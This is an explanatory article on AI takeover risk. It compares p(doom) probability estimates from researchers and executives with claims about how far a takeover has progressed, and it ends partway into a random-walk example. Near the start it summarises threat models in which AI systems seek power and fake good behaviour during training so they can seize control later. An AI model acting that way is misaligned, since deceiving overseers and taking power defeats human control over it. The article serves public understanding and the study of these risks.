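# Claims about the probability and progress of AI takeover, and how warnings from technology figures are received

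## What are probability claims and progress claims about AI takeover?

An AI takeover is an event or process in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. None has happened. Since about 2023, AI researchers and company executives have argued in public about how likely a takeover is, and many have given a number, such as a 10% chance within a decade. Statements about this likelihood are probability claims. Other people talk as if the world were already partway to a takeover, and statements of that kind are progress claims. The two kinds of claim mean quite different things, although they sound alike, especially when both include a percentage.

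### Takeover, extinction and disempowerment

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) sets out the main argument for worrying about takeover in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, without endorsing all of it. In this argument, AI systems may come to outperform people in many domains and to run much of the economy and the armed forces. Some of them will probably choose actions because they promote a goal, either because engineers built them that way or because training happened to produce it. Money, computing power and political influence help with nearly any goal, so these systems might try to get a great deal of all three. And nobody yet knows how to make sure that their goals include respect for people, which researchers call the alignment problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a capable enough system with the wrong goals could fake good behaviour during training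 and take power later, when human overseers could no longer tell the difference.

Every step of this is open to dispute. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI, has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". The other two winners that year, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, take the threat seriously.

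Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that people could suffer in an AI takeover. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they would not otherwise do. A basketball coach also has power over the team, but that power is legitimate because the players have agreed to it. Incapacitation means that people can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or build a decent life. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Most writing on takeover is about disenfranchisement, which can happen without the other two. For example, a population could be healthy, rich and free in its daily life and still have no say in where the world was going.

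*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's long-term direction, and of any realistic means of restoring it. The second condition is hard to meet. People routinely delegate decisions to machines while keeping the power to change the arrangement, so extensive delegation doesn't by itself show that they could never reverse it.

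Human extinction is simpler to define. It means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions but left some survivors would not be extinction, so Sienicki and Sienicki hold arguments for extinction to a higher standard than arguments for disaster. People live in widely scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so an argument that AI could wreck the world's institutions must also explain how everyone left would die. Writers on the subject use "existential catastrophe" to cover extinction, permanent disempowerment and a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors could never recover.

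These outcomes overlap, but none of them is just another name for takeover:

| Case | AI takeover? | Extinction? | Permanent disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize lasting control and people live on in comfort | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems seize control and everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone uses AI to make a weapon that kills everyone | No | Yes | Only in the sense that the dead have no influence |
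| A small group uses AI to seize power for good | No | No | For most people, though not for the species |
| People hand over decisions bit by bit and cannot take them back | Depends on the definition | No | Yes |

The weapon case is not far-fetched by the standards of this debate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 guide for general readers, lists two broad routes to catastrophe: loss of control and the deliberate use of very powerful AI as a weapon.

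The last row is harder to classify. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) concerns the risk from many small steps in AI development. It draws on earlier work describing a slow handover of control, in which institutions automate because competitors that automate are faster. Bales does not count this as takeover, because no system actively seizes anything. Under the broader definition used here, it becomes takeover once people want control back and cannot get it, though others could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

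A takeover could also make extinction more likely. Many important decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity continues, and Bales points out that a takeover would remove that safeguard. But either can happen without the other, so a person's estimate for one does not determine their estimate for the other. Someone who expects AI systems to take over and leave people alive will consider takeover more likely than extinction, while someone who worries mainly about engineered plagues may consider extinction more likely.

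### Subjective and conditional probability

The percentages people quote for AI takeover or human extinction are subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief expressed as numbers between 0% and 100%. Neither event has ever happened, so we can't estimate its probability from past cases the way an insurer estimates the risk of a house fire by counting past fires.

*What is "p(doom)"?*, an entry on the educational website AISafety.info, explains the idea with a sports match in which a spectator thinks team A has a 20% chance of winning. The 20% describes how the spectator would bet, not a record of past results, since the teams may never have played each other. At odds of 4 to 1 against team A, a person who bets against it risks four dollars to win one. For the spectator, the expected gain from that bet is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so these are the odds at which the spectator has no reason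 to prefer either side.

Such numbers are imprecise. According to the same entry, a person's figure may drift from day to day without any new information. Hinton, who gives a figure when asked, told CNN that anyone who estimates such odds is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reported. The case for using numbers anyway is that words are even less precise. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as an optimist about AI. When an interviewer asked whether that meant a 0% chance of doom, Khan replied that it was more like 15%, which plenty of people would call pessimistic.

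A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. Suppose that a traveller has to change trains. If the first train runs late, the chance of missing the second is 60%. If the first train is on time, the chance is only 2%. And suppose that the first train runs late one day in five. The overall chance of missing the connection is then

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.136,

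or about 14%. A traveller who says "60%" and one who says "14%" may agree about everything. They have just answered different questions.

A reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that the chance of an AI catastrophe could be far lower with effective worldwide regulation than if nobody does anything. Quoting a single number hides this difference and can make it look as if human choices do not affect the risk.

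Sienicki and Sienicki split the overall risk in the way that the train example does. Let C stand for a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and E for any of the permanent outcomes defined above: extinction, unrecoverable collapse or disempowerment. Written with the usual vertical bar for "given", the overall probability is

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C).

The first term covers disasters from which humanity never recovers. The second covers permanent outcomes that happen without any disaster, most obviously gradual disempowerment. A person who thinks only of explosions and plagues will leave out the second term. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula, but it shows which numbers a person would need.

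### Where "p(doom)" came from

"P(doom)" is shorthand for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Speakers define the catastrophe differently.

The presumed first use of the term "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and, increasingly, about AI. The comment asked why p(doom) had "been so consistently overestimated" and offered attention-seeking as one possible reason: "Doom sells." Tyler was writing about doom in general, not specifically from AI. Tyler's targets included the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists have for decades set at a few minutes to midnight, and the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Century* had mentioned a probability of 0.5.

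For more than a decade p(doom) was jargon, and partly a joke, among LessWrong readers and some AI researchers. That changed in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. In May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks. That month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI division and Anthropic signed it. By July, executives and safety researchers had been offering "P(doom)" predictions for months, according to the philosopher Nir Eisikovits's article *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* (2023), which also ran in The Conversation. Eisikovits thought the fears were overblown and expected AI to wear away human judgement rather than end the world.

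Some people who used the term "p(doom)" soon tired of it. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, published at the start of 2024, Isaac King complained that people meant different things by the term, and urged them to specify exactly which future events their number covers when talking to someone who understands probability. King also thought that quoting a high p(doom) had become a way to signal membership in a particular social group. Journalists nevertheless kept asking prominent people for their number.

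### How the two kinds of claim differ

"There is a 20% chance of takeover" is a probability claim, meaning that takeover might happen in the future but there is an 80% chance it won't. A progress claim, such as "We are 20% of the way to takeover," describes the present. It means that a process with takeover as its endpoint has begun and is a fifth complete, whether or not it ever finishes.

A probability claim about AI takeover can be true while the matching progress claim is false, and vice versa. (A subjective probability is a belief, so "true" here means something like "well supported by the evidence".) A student who has finished the first year of a five-year degree is 20% of the way to graduating but may have a 90% chance of getting there. An applicant with weak grades may have a 20% chance of graduating but has made no progress. Suppose that people could take back tomorrow any power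 that today's AI systems hold, but that the evidence supports a 20% chance that later systems will seize power people cannot take back. Then the 20% probability claim is right, but a claim that AI is 20% of the way to takeover is wrong. Suppose instead that AI systems had already gained, on some agreed measure, a fifth of the control they would need, but that governments had noticed and were about to switch them off. Then the progress claim would be right, and 20% would be much too high as a probability.

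A progress claim makes sense only if takeover can be partial, and there is some reason to think it can. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it is not all-or-nothing. People can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, and one group can lose it while another does not. On this view, humanity could already have lost some control to quite ordinary AI. But the same point makes a single percentage hard to justify, because losses at a low level need not lead to losses at a higher one, and it is not obvious how to add them up.

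### Why the speaker matters

Most people who hear either kind of claim cannot check it. There is no scientific way to determine the odds, as Axios noted, and the arguments behind the estimates are long and technical. The leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they have released, so the public cannot see some of the relevant evidence. Listeners instead decide whether to believe the speaker, which they feel better able to judge.

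People who make these claims very often work for an AI company or have just left one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least five notable departures over safety or mass statements since 2023. They include Hinton's exit from Google, the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in 2024, and a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The most widely read was Jacob Coxon's warning on resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. Such people have seen things that outsiders have not, but they may also have shares, rivals, reputations or political aims. A listener who knows this can reasonably wonder whether their claims reflect what they have seen or those other interests.

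Listeners also influence one another. Economists call it an "information cascade" when so many people have visibly accepted a belief that those who encounter it later copy them instead of relying on their own judgement. Lichtenberg connects this with Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim starts to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of a warning's audience is poor evidence of whether it is true.

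## What does a percentage such as 10% refer to?

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios reported the post the next morning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The estimate is unusually specific for a p(doom) because it has both an outcome and a period. But a reader still can't tell whether Hubinger assumed that someone builds AI far more capable than today's, whether he allowed for government intervention, or how much the number already reflected colleagues' views.

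Someone who says only "10%" hasn't specified which outcome they mean, over what period, under what conditions, or whether they have adjusted for other people's views. Changing any one of these can change the number a great deal, even if the person's beliefs stay the same.

### Outcome and period

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, gave several estimates in 2023 of what could follow the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. One was a 20% chance that most humans die within 10 years of that point. Another was a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same 10 years. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of the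 view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A journalist could fairly report either number as Christiano's p(doom).

A reader of King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* sketched a conversation in which such percentages cause a misunderstanding. Alice and Bob both think that AI will very likely disempower humanity, and neither is particularly worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and reports 90%. Bob counts only extinction, reports 5%, and says that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects people to stay in charge, but he is 95% sure that they won't. Two people can also report the same number with very different outcomes in mind. A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* thought it plausible that AI systems would take the resources of the wider universe for themselves without exterminating humanity, and considered this much preferable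 to extinction.

The time periods vary even more. King's list of possible meanings includes death from AI within 5 to 10 years and within 80 to 200 years, and King thought the podcaster Lex Fridman meant death from AI at any time in the future. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% in 2024 for "an undefined time period". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011 for the year after human-level AI arrives, whenever that might be. A longer period can't lower the probability of a given outcome, so a person can consistently give 5% by 2030 and 40% by 2100.

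### Conditions and other people's views

Many estimates assume that somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches them. Others assume that nobody does much to prevent a disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a September 2026 post in which Christiano made both assumptions. Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment". Someone could agree and still consider takeover unlikely, because they expect alignment to improve first or expect nobody to build superintelligence soon.

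Reporters sometimes add a condition when they retell a claim. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, summarised Hubinger's claim as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger's sentence doesn't contain. This makes the claim weaker, because if the risk is 10% without safeguards and there is a fair chance of getting good ones, the overall risk is below 10%, whereas Hubinger put it above. Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low", according to the news site GDN Online, and worried that AI might soon start to develop and improve itself. The figure presumably depends on how likely Hubinger thinks that is.

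Geoffrey Hinton has been unusually open about adjusting his estimate for other people's views. In June 2024, at a question-and-answer session with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, he put the existential risk at more than 50%, but explained that other people thought it was lower and that a figure accounting for everybody's opinions would be more like 10% to 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only the figure of more than 50%, while newspapers mostly quote 10% to 20%.

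A person deciding what to do should generally use their adjusted estimate, since other people may know things that they don't. But anyone who wants to combine several people's opinions needs the unadjusted estimates. Suppose Ann's own reasoning gives 10%, and she tells Ben. Ben's own reasoning gives 50%, but he averages the two figures and announces 30%. Averaging their announcements gives 20%, because Ann's opinion is counted twice, while averaging the estimates they each reached on their own gives 30%.

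Something similar may have happened with the most quoted estimate. At a technology conference in March 2024, Elon Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. In a CBS interview in April 2025, Hinton spoke of "happening to agree with Elon Musk" on a 10% to 20% chance of takeover (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). People who count these as independent estimates are probably counting some of the same opinion twice.

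### Prominent estimates

The table below gives some of the most quoted estimates, with the speakers' own words in quotation marks. Besides the METR and CBS interviews, Hinton gave a figure on BBC radio in December 2024, which Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave one at a Fortune conference, which Oreskovic's *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (2023) covered. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All with Daniel H Wilson* quoted a second figure from him in autumn 2023, and Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported a third figure from a summit in Washington. Yoshua Bengio gave his estimate to Australia's ABC News. The wording of Yann LeCun's comparison with nuclear war and of the estimate by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, comes from Axios, which did not date the original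 remarks.

| Speaker and date | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Conditions | Adjusted for others' views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, June 2024 | "more than 50 percent" | Existential threat | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Hinton, June 2024, same session | 10% to 20% | Existential threat | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Hinton, December 2024 | "10% to 20%" | Human extinction | 30 years | Not stated | Not stated |
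| Hinton, April 2025 | "sort of 10% to 20%" | AI systems "will take over" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Musk, March 2024 | About 10% or 20% | AI ends humanity | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but he cited Hinton |
| Amodei, July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, by October 2023 | 10% to 25% | "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
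| Amodei, September 2025 | "25%" | "things go really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bengio, July 2023 | "around, like, 20 percent" | "it turns out catastrophic" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | ">10%" | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" | Not stated | Not stated |
| LeCun, by April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
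| LeCun, undated | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Yampolskiy, undated | 99.99% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Yudkowsky, undated | Above 95%, in published lists | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Even one person's estimates are hard to compare over time. Amodei went from "maybe 10% or 20%" to 25% in two years, but the outcome also changed from something going wrong with AI to things going "really, really badly", so the increase may not reflect growing alarm. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the outcome as a "society-ending disaster", which is more specific than anything in Amodei's sentence. Hinton gave 10% to 20% both for extinction within 30 years and for takeover with no period given, although a takeover could leave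 people alive. He calls such figures wild guesses, so his range is probably too imprecise to reflect the difference.

Published estimates from Yampolskiy range from 99.9% to 99.999999%, and at least one of them covers the next 100 years. The lowest leaves humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance and the highest a 1 in 100 million chance, which is 100,000 times smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares's book If Anyone Builds It corrects a remark by Hinton that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident, and calls that "an insane degree of confidence". The book's main claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Because this claim is conditional, an overall probability also requires an estimate of how likely it is that someone builds one.

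### Converting one kind of number into another

Suppose that someone gives takeover a 20% chance by 2040 if superintelligence exists by then, and gives superintelligence a 50% chance of existing by then. Superintelligence then contributes

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10,

or 10%, to the overall chance of takeover by 2040. Takeover by weaker systems would add to this. If it had a 2% chance in the case where superintelligence does not arrive, the total would be 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. Both parts of the calculation have to use the same deadline. A 20% chance of takeover at some time after superintelligence arrives would be the wrong number to multiply, because superintelligence might arrive in late 2039 and take over in 2045.

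Bengio's 2023 estimate of about 20% was based partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI systems or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale. If the second chance is conditional on the first, these multiply to more than 25%. The estimate was lower, so it presumably included at least one other step, such as the chance that the attack succeeds.

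Two people can also reach 10% for opposite reasons. Carla thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of taking over. Dev puts those chances at 11% and 90%. Multiplying each pair gives about 10%. If a company announces superintelligence in 2030, and both believe it but learn nothing else, Carla's estimate of the chance of takeover rises to 20% and Dev's to 90%. Nobody could have told from their original totals that they disagreed about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

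To convert a total over several years into a yearly figure, it helps to use a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the chance of getting through ten years without a takeover is (1 − h)^10. A 10% chance of takeover over those ten years means that

1 − (1 − h)^10 = 0.10, so h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

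or about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low. The reason is that the risk in year ten only matters if no takeover happened in years one to nine, so ten yearly risks of 1% add up to only about 9.6%.

Hubinger's estimate can be compared with Hinton's in the same way. Spread evenly, Hinton's 10% to 20% over 30 years comes to between 0.35% and 0.74% a year, or roughly 3.5% to 7% over a decade. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is therefore the more pessimistic estimate for extinction, although it looks less pessimistic if only the percentages are compared.

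A constant hazard rate is a convenient assumption but probably wrong. If AI will be too weak to take over for five years, then a 10% chance over the decade means no risk in the first five years and about 2.1% a year in the next five. The assumption matters much more over longer periods. At a constant 1.05% a year, the chance of takeover within a century is about 65%. But someone might say 10% because they doubt whether alignment is solvable at all, and expect AI to take over within ten years if it isn't and the danger to pass if it is. Their estimate for the century would still be 10%.

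### Forecasts and warnings

Imagine that an engineer inspects a dam and concludes that it has a 40% chance of failing this winter without repairs, and a 2% chance with them. The engineer expects the town to pay for repairs with an 80% chance. The overall chance of failure is then

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.096,

or about 10%. If a resident asks whether the dam will fail, the engineer's best answer is 10%. If the council asks what happens if it does nothing, the answer is 40%. The first is a forecast that includes the town's response, and the second is a warning about what happens without one.

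Now suppose that the council pays for the repairs and the dam holds. The 40% applied to a winter without repairs, so this outcome doesn't show that the engineer was scaremongering, even if a resident complains that it does. It doesn't confirm the warning either, because the dam would also have held if the engineer had made up the danger. When a disaster is averted, people therefore have to judge the warning by the evidence for it, such as any deep cracks the builders found when they opened the wall.

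Amodei's January 2026 essay is mostly a warning in this sense. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei expects superhuman AI to do civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and well. If governments did so and nothing terrible happened, Amodei would not have been wrong. The essay *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a forecast, putting p(doom) at about 80%. Most of the other 20% comes from the possibility that the US government stops anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. If 15 of those 20 points came from government action, and such action always worked, p(doom) without it would be 0.80 / 0.85, or about 94%.

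Using a forecast in place of a warning can do harm whether the number is low or high. Someone may have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to take the danger seriously, and a government that hears the low number may conclude that it has nothing to do. A high number can encourage fatalism. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that people may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. If most people mean that it won't and everyone hears that it can't, they may give up on a disaster they could have prevented. Someone who can't influence the outcome and only wants to plan around it still needs an overall forecast.

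A warning can also mislead if it assumes unrealistic conditions. In a discussion of *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post that reproduces a thread by Yudkowsky, one participant suggested giving the probability of doom on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques. Another objected that developers will have different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence, so this number may be much higher than the real risk.

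### Is p(doom) too vague to use?

Yudkowsky would like people to stop using p(doom), even though many assume that he invented it. He objects that a useful estimate has to be conditional on what people do, and that people with the same number may have very different models of the world. Most people who give a number have also had no training in putting numbers on their beliefs. He compares p(doom), as people use it, to an astrological sign, something to tell others about yourself. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, refused to give an interviewer a number because asking for off-the-cuff figures "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

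Critics also worry about herding, since people who know which numbers their colleagues find respectable may drift toward them or keep quiet. *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes this and doesn't present the term as especially worth spreading. But it argues that herding would happen without explicit numbers too, and that asking for a number is a fast way to find out where somebody stands. On its account, an employee of an AI company who says "less than 1%" has probably not come across the main arguments, so the conversation should start there. If the employee says 80%, the conversation can go straight to what people in that job ought to do. The first inference assumes that nobody who understands the arguments could reject them, and LeCun is a fairly obvious reason to doubt that. Even so, the answer shows that there is a large disagreement, and the natural next step is to ask why.

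Yudkowsky prefers to ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. Several participants in the discussion found this harder to interpret than p(doom). They wanted to know whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. One of them thought "What's your P(AI takeover)?" was a reasonable question, and said that anyone working to prevent takeover needs at least rough probabilities to choose between plans. This participant objected to p(doom) mainly because it lumps takeover and extinction together.

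Much of this dispute is about how much precision people expect. People who give estimates of 0.1%, 20% and 95% almost certainly disagree about something important, whatever each of them means by doom, but the gap between 10% and 20% may come entirely from different definitions. For some decisions, that gap wouldn't matter. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* treats a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe as more than enough reason to try to pause AI, and its author thinks differences above that level rarely affect what to do. People who favour a less drastic policy, or who think a pause would have serious downsides, may need a more exact number.

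A few extra words can make the question clearer by naming an event and a date. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability of "Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100". Krakovna said about 20%, off the top of her head. It is still unclear what conditions her estimate assumes.

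## What can it mean to say that AI takeover is 20% of the way along?

No prominent researcher or executive seems to have said that AI takeover is 20% of the way along, so the sentence is hypothetical. People usually put numbers on the probability of takeover and describe its progress without them. The nearest real example is from Bureau of AI, an AI governance organisation. Its *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) put "how far AI has taken over" at 40.5 out of 100 and projected that human control would end in December 2031.

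The index combines twelve public measures. On each, 0 is the level when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, and 100 is the point at which AI would effectively be in charge. Bureau of AI takes a weighted average, with the largest weight (32%) on what AI does on its own, and subtracts a few points for AI rules in force. The index stood at 19.0 in April 2025 and 22.6 in May, so by this standard, which is itself open to question, the statement that AI takeover is 20% of the way along would have been true that spring.

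### Endpoint, scale and path

Saying that AI takeover is 20% of the way along assumes a particular endpoint and that events are heading towards it. A train passing Peterborough is about 20% of the way from London to Edinburgh but about 40% of the way to York, and no percentage makes sense for Bristol, because the line doesn't go there. The figure also doesn't mean that takeover will happen, just as a passenger who is 20% of the way to Edinburgh can still get off at the next station.

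A progress claim about AI takeover likewise needs an agreed endpoint, a scale for measuring the distance and a path that leads there. Small changes to the endpoint can matter a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. A much weaker milestone, "adequacy", requires only that AI could make some progress without people, however slowly. Cotra writes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. If the process began four years ago, it is 50% complete with an endpoint four years from now, but only 25% complete with an endpoint twelve years from now.

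The path is even harder to establish, because no takeover has ever happened and nobody knows what the early part of one looks like. For example, the AI Overlord Index counts technology companies' spending on buildings and machines, and court cases involving material that AI made up. Both could grow for decades with people firmly in charge. Early on, a takeover and a world with very useful AI under human control might look much the same.

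### Five readings of the sentence

**Time.** The sentence could mean that a fifth of the time between the start of the process and the takeover has passed. Checking this requires knowing both dates. If the process started with ChatGPT, four years ago, takeover will come in 2042. If it started with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field of AI got its name, takeover will come in 2306.

Some forecasts would make the share far higher than 20%. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If they did, 80% to 89% of the time from ChatGPT's launch to takeover would already have passed. But Christiano was describing a risk, and called for a pause to reduce it. Without a takeover, there is no end date from which to calculate the share, so anyone who makes the claim in this sense is also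 predicting that takeover will happen.

**Capability.** The claim could also mean that AI has a fifth of the ability it would need to take over. To check that, someone would have to choose a unit of ability and find out how much of it a takeover would require.

How far along AI is depends heavily on the unit of measurement, as a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten shows. The post discussed a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that relates AI's abilities to computing power, measured in arithmetic operations. It put the AI of the time at 10^24 operations and AI that could do every human job at 10^35, which is eleven factors of ten higher. The position of AI that could do 20% of jobs was much less clear. The post considered placing it anywhere from nine factors of ten to less than one below AI that could do every job. So AI that is 20% of the way along when measured in jobs could be about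 a fifth of the way along when measured in factors of ten of computing power, or more than nine-tenths.

Neither scale measures the ability to take over. AI could do every job while people kept the power to switch it off. A system that was bad at most jobs might still be dangerous if it was good enough at hacking and persuasion. Published scores of progress toward AGI have the same limitation.

**Steps.** Takeover could also be 20% of the way along in the sense that AI has completed one of five required steps. This measure depends on having a complete list of the steps and a reason to think each is necessary.

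The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI) and an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. Narayanan expects the same in other fields, because people will still do the work between tasks once AI can do every task that people know how to specify. On this view, AI could complete an early step on the list without bringing the later ones much closer.

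Counting steps also leaves out how hard the remaining ones are. Suppose AI has completed one of five steps, and each of the other four has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has. The chance of completing all four is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

The claim could also mean that people have handed a fifth of their decisions to AI. Even within a single company, that share depends on what one counts. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its AI model Claude leads more than a quarter of the company's research and development work and takes part in more than 90% of tasks, according to Digital Journal's *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* (2026).

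A measure for a whole society would also need to weight decisions by importance. Software chooses which advertisement to show billions of times a day, and if each choice counted as much as an order to launch a missile, machines would have passed 20% long ago. And takeover requires that people can't take the decisions back. Anthropic could presumably tell its staff to do the work themselves tomorrow, with some disruption. If only irreversible handovers count, AI's share of the company's decisions may be zero.

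**Probability.** Finally, the speaker may just mean that takeover has a 20% chance of happening. In 2023, Christiano gave AI takeover a 10% to 20% chance (Bove, 2023), which someone could easily retell as "we're up to 20% of the way there". Supporting a claim about probability requires evidence about what is likely to happen, but no scale of progress.

One way to find out whether a speaker means a probability is to ask what would change the number. If the major governments unexpectedly signed a treaty against training more powerful AI, and everyone expected them to keep it, the probability of takeover should fall the same day. But AI systems would be as capable as the day before and would be making the same decisions, so a measure of progress based on their capabilities or on the decisions they make wouldn't change.

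### Why the scale matters

Suppose that some quantity has reached 1% of its target and keeps doubling. It goes to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, and passes 100% during the seventh doubling. The exact number of doublings, n, satisfies

2^n = 100, so n = log₂(100) ≈ 6.6.

A quantity that is 1% of the way to its endpoint will reach 100% in less than seven years if it doubles every year. If it took seven years to reach 1% and keeps growing by the same amount each year, it will need another 693 years.

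A quantity at 20% of its target needs only log₂(5), or about 2.3, more doublings to reach it. Growing from 1% to 100% takes 6.6 doublings, and 4.3 of them are complete at 20%, so someone counting doublings could reasonably say the quantity is 65% of the way there from 1%. A person who hears "20%" and feels there is plenty of time has assumed linear growth, perhaps without noticing.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil likes to illustrate this with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA. In his account, scientists had sequenced only 1% of the genome about seven years into the fifteen-year project, and critics said the rest would take 700 years. Kurzweil replied that 1% was only seven doublings from 100%, so the project was nearly done, and it finished about seven years later.

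The project's record supports the main point of this story, that extrapolating in a straight line would have been badly wrong, but not the steady doubling. The project began in October 1990 and was declared finished in April 2003, more than two years early. At the halfway point, in the spring of 1998, only a few per cent of the sequence was finished. Scientists spent much of the early period mapping the genome and developing cheaper sequencing methods, and began pilot projects for large-scale sequencing only in 1996. Coverage by a rough draft later rose from about 10% to about 90% in roughly fifteen months, which is more than three doublings. Turning the draft into a finished sequence took almost three more years. Competition also affected the pace, because the company Celera had set out in 1998 to sequence the genome first.

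The genome is also an unusually easy case, because it has about three billion letters and the project had money and a plan for reading them. Even so, the version that scientists called finished in 2003 lacked about 8% of the genome, and others filled in the rest in 2022. AI takeover has no agreed total against which to measure progress, and most people want to stop it.

The AI Overlord Index shows how much a forecast can depend on the assumed growth pattern. The index rose from 29.0 to 40.5 in the year to October 2026. Bureau of AI assumes it will keep gaining 11.5 points a year, which would bring it to 100 in December 2031. But the same rise is also an increase of about 40%, and if the index grew by that percentage every year, it would reach 100 in about mid-2029. One year of data can't show which assumption is better, and the index could also level off well below 100.

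### When progress and probability coincide

In one simple case, being 20% of the way to takeover does mean a 20% chance of getting there. Suppose a counter starts on square 2 of a row numbered 0 to 10. Square 0 means that people have averted takeover for good, and square 10 means that takeover has happened. Each turn, the counter moves one square forward or back on the flip of a fair coin, and it stops when it reaches either end. Mathematicians call this a random walk.

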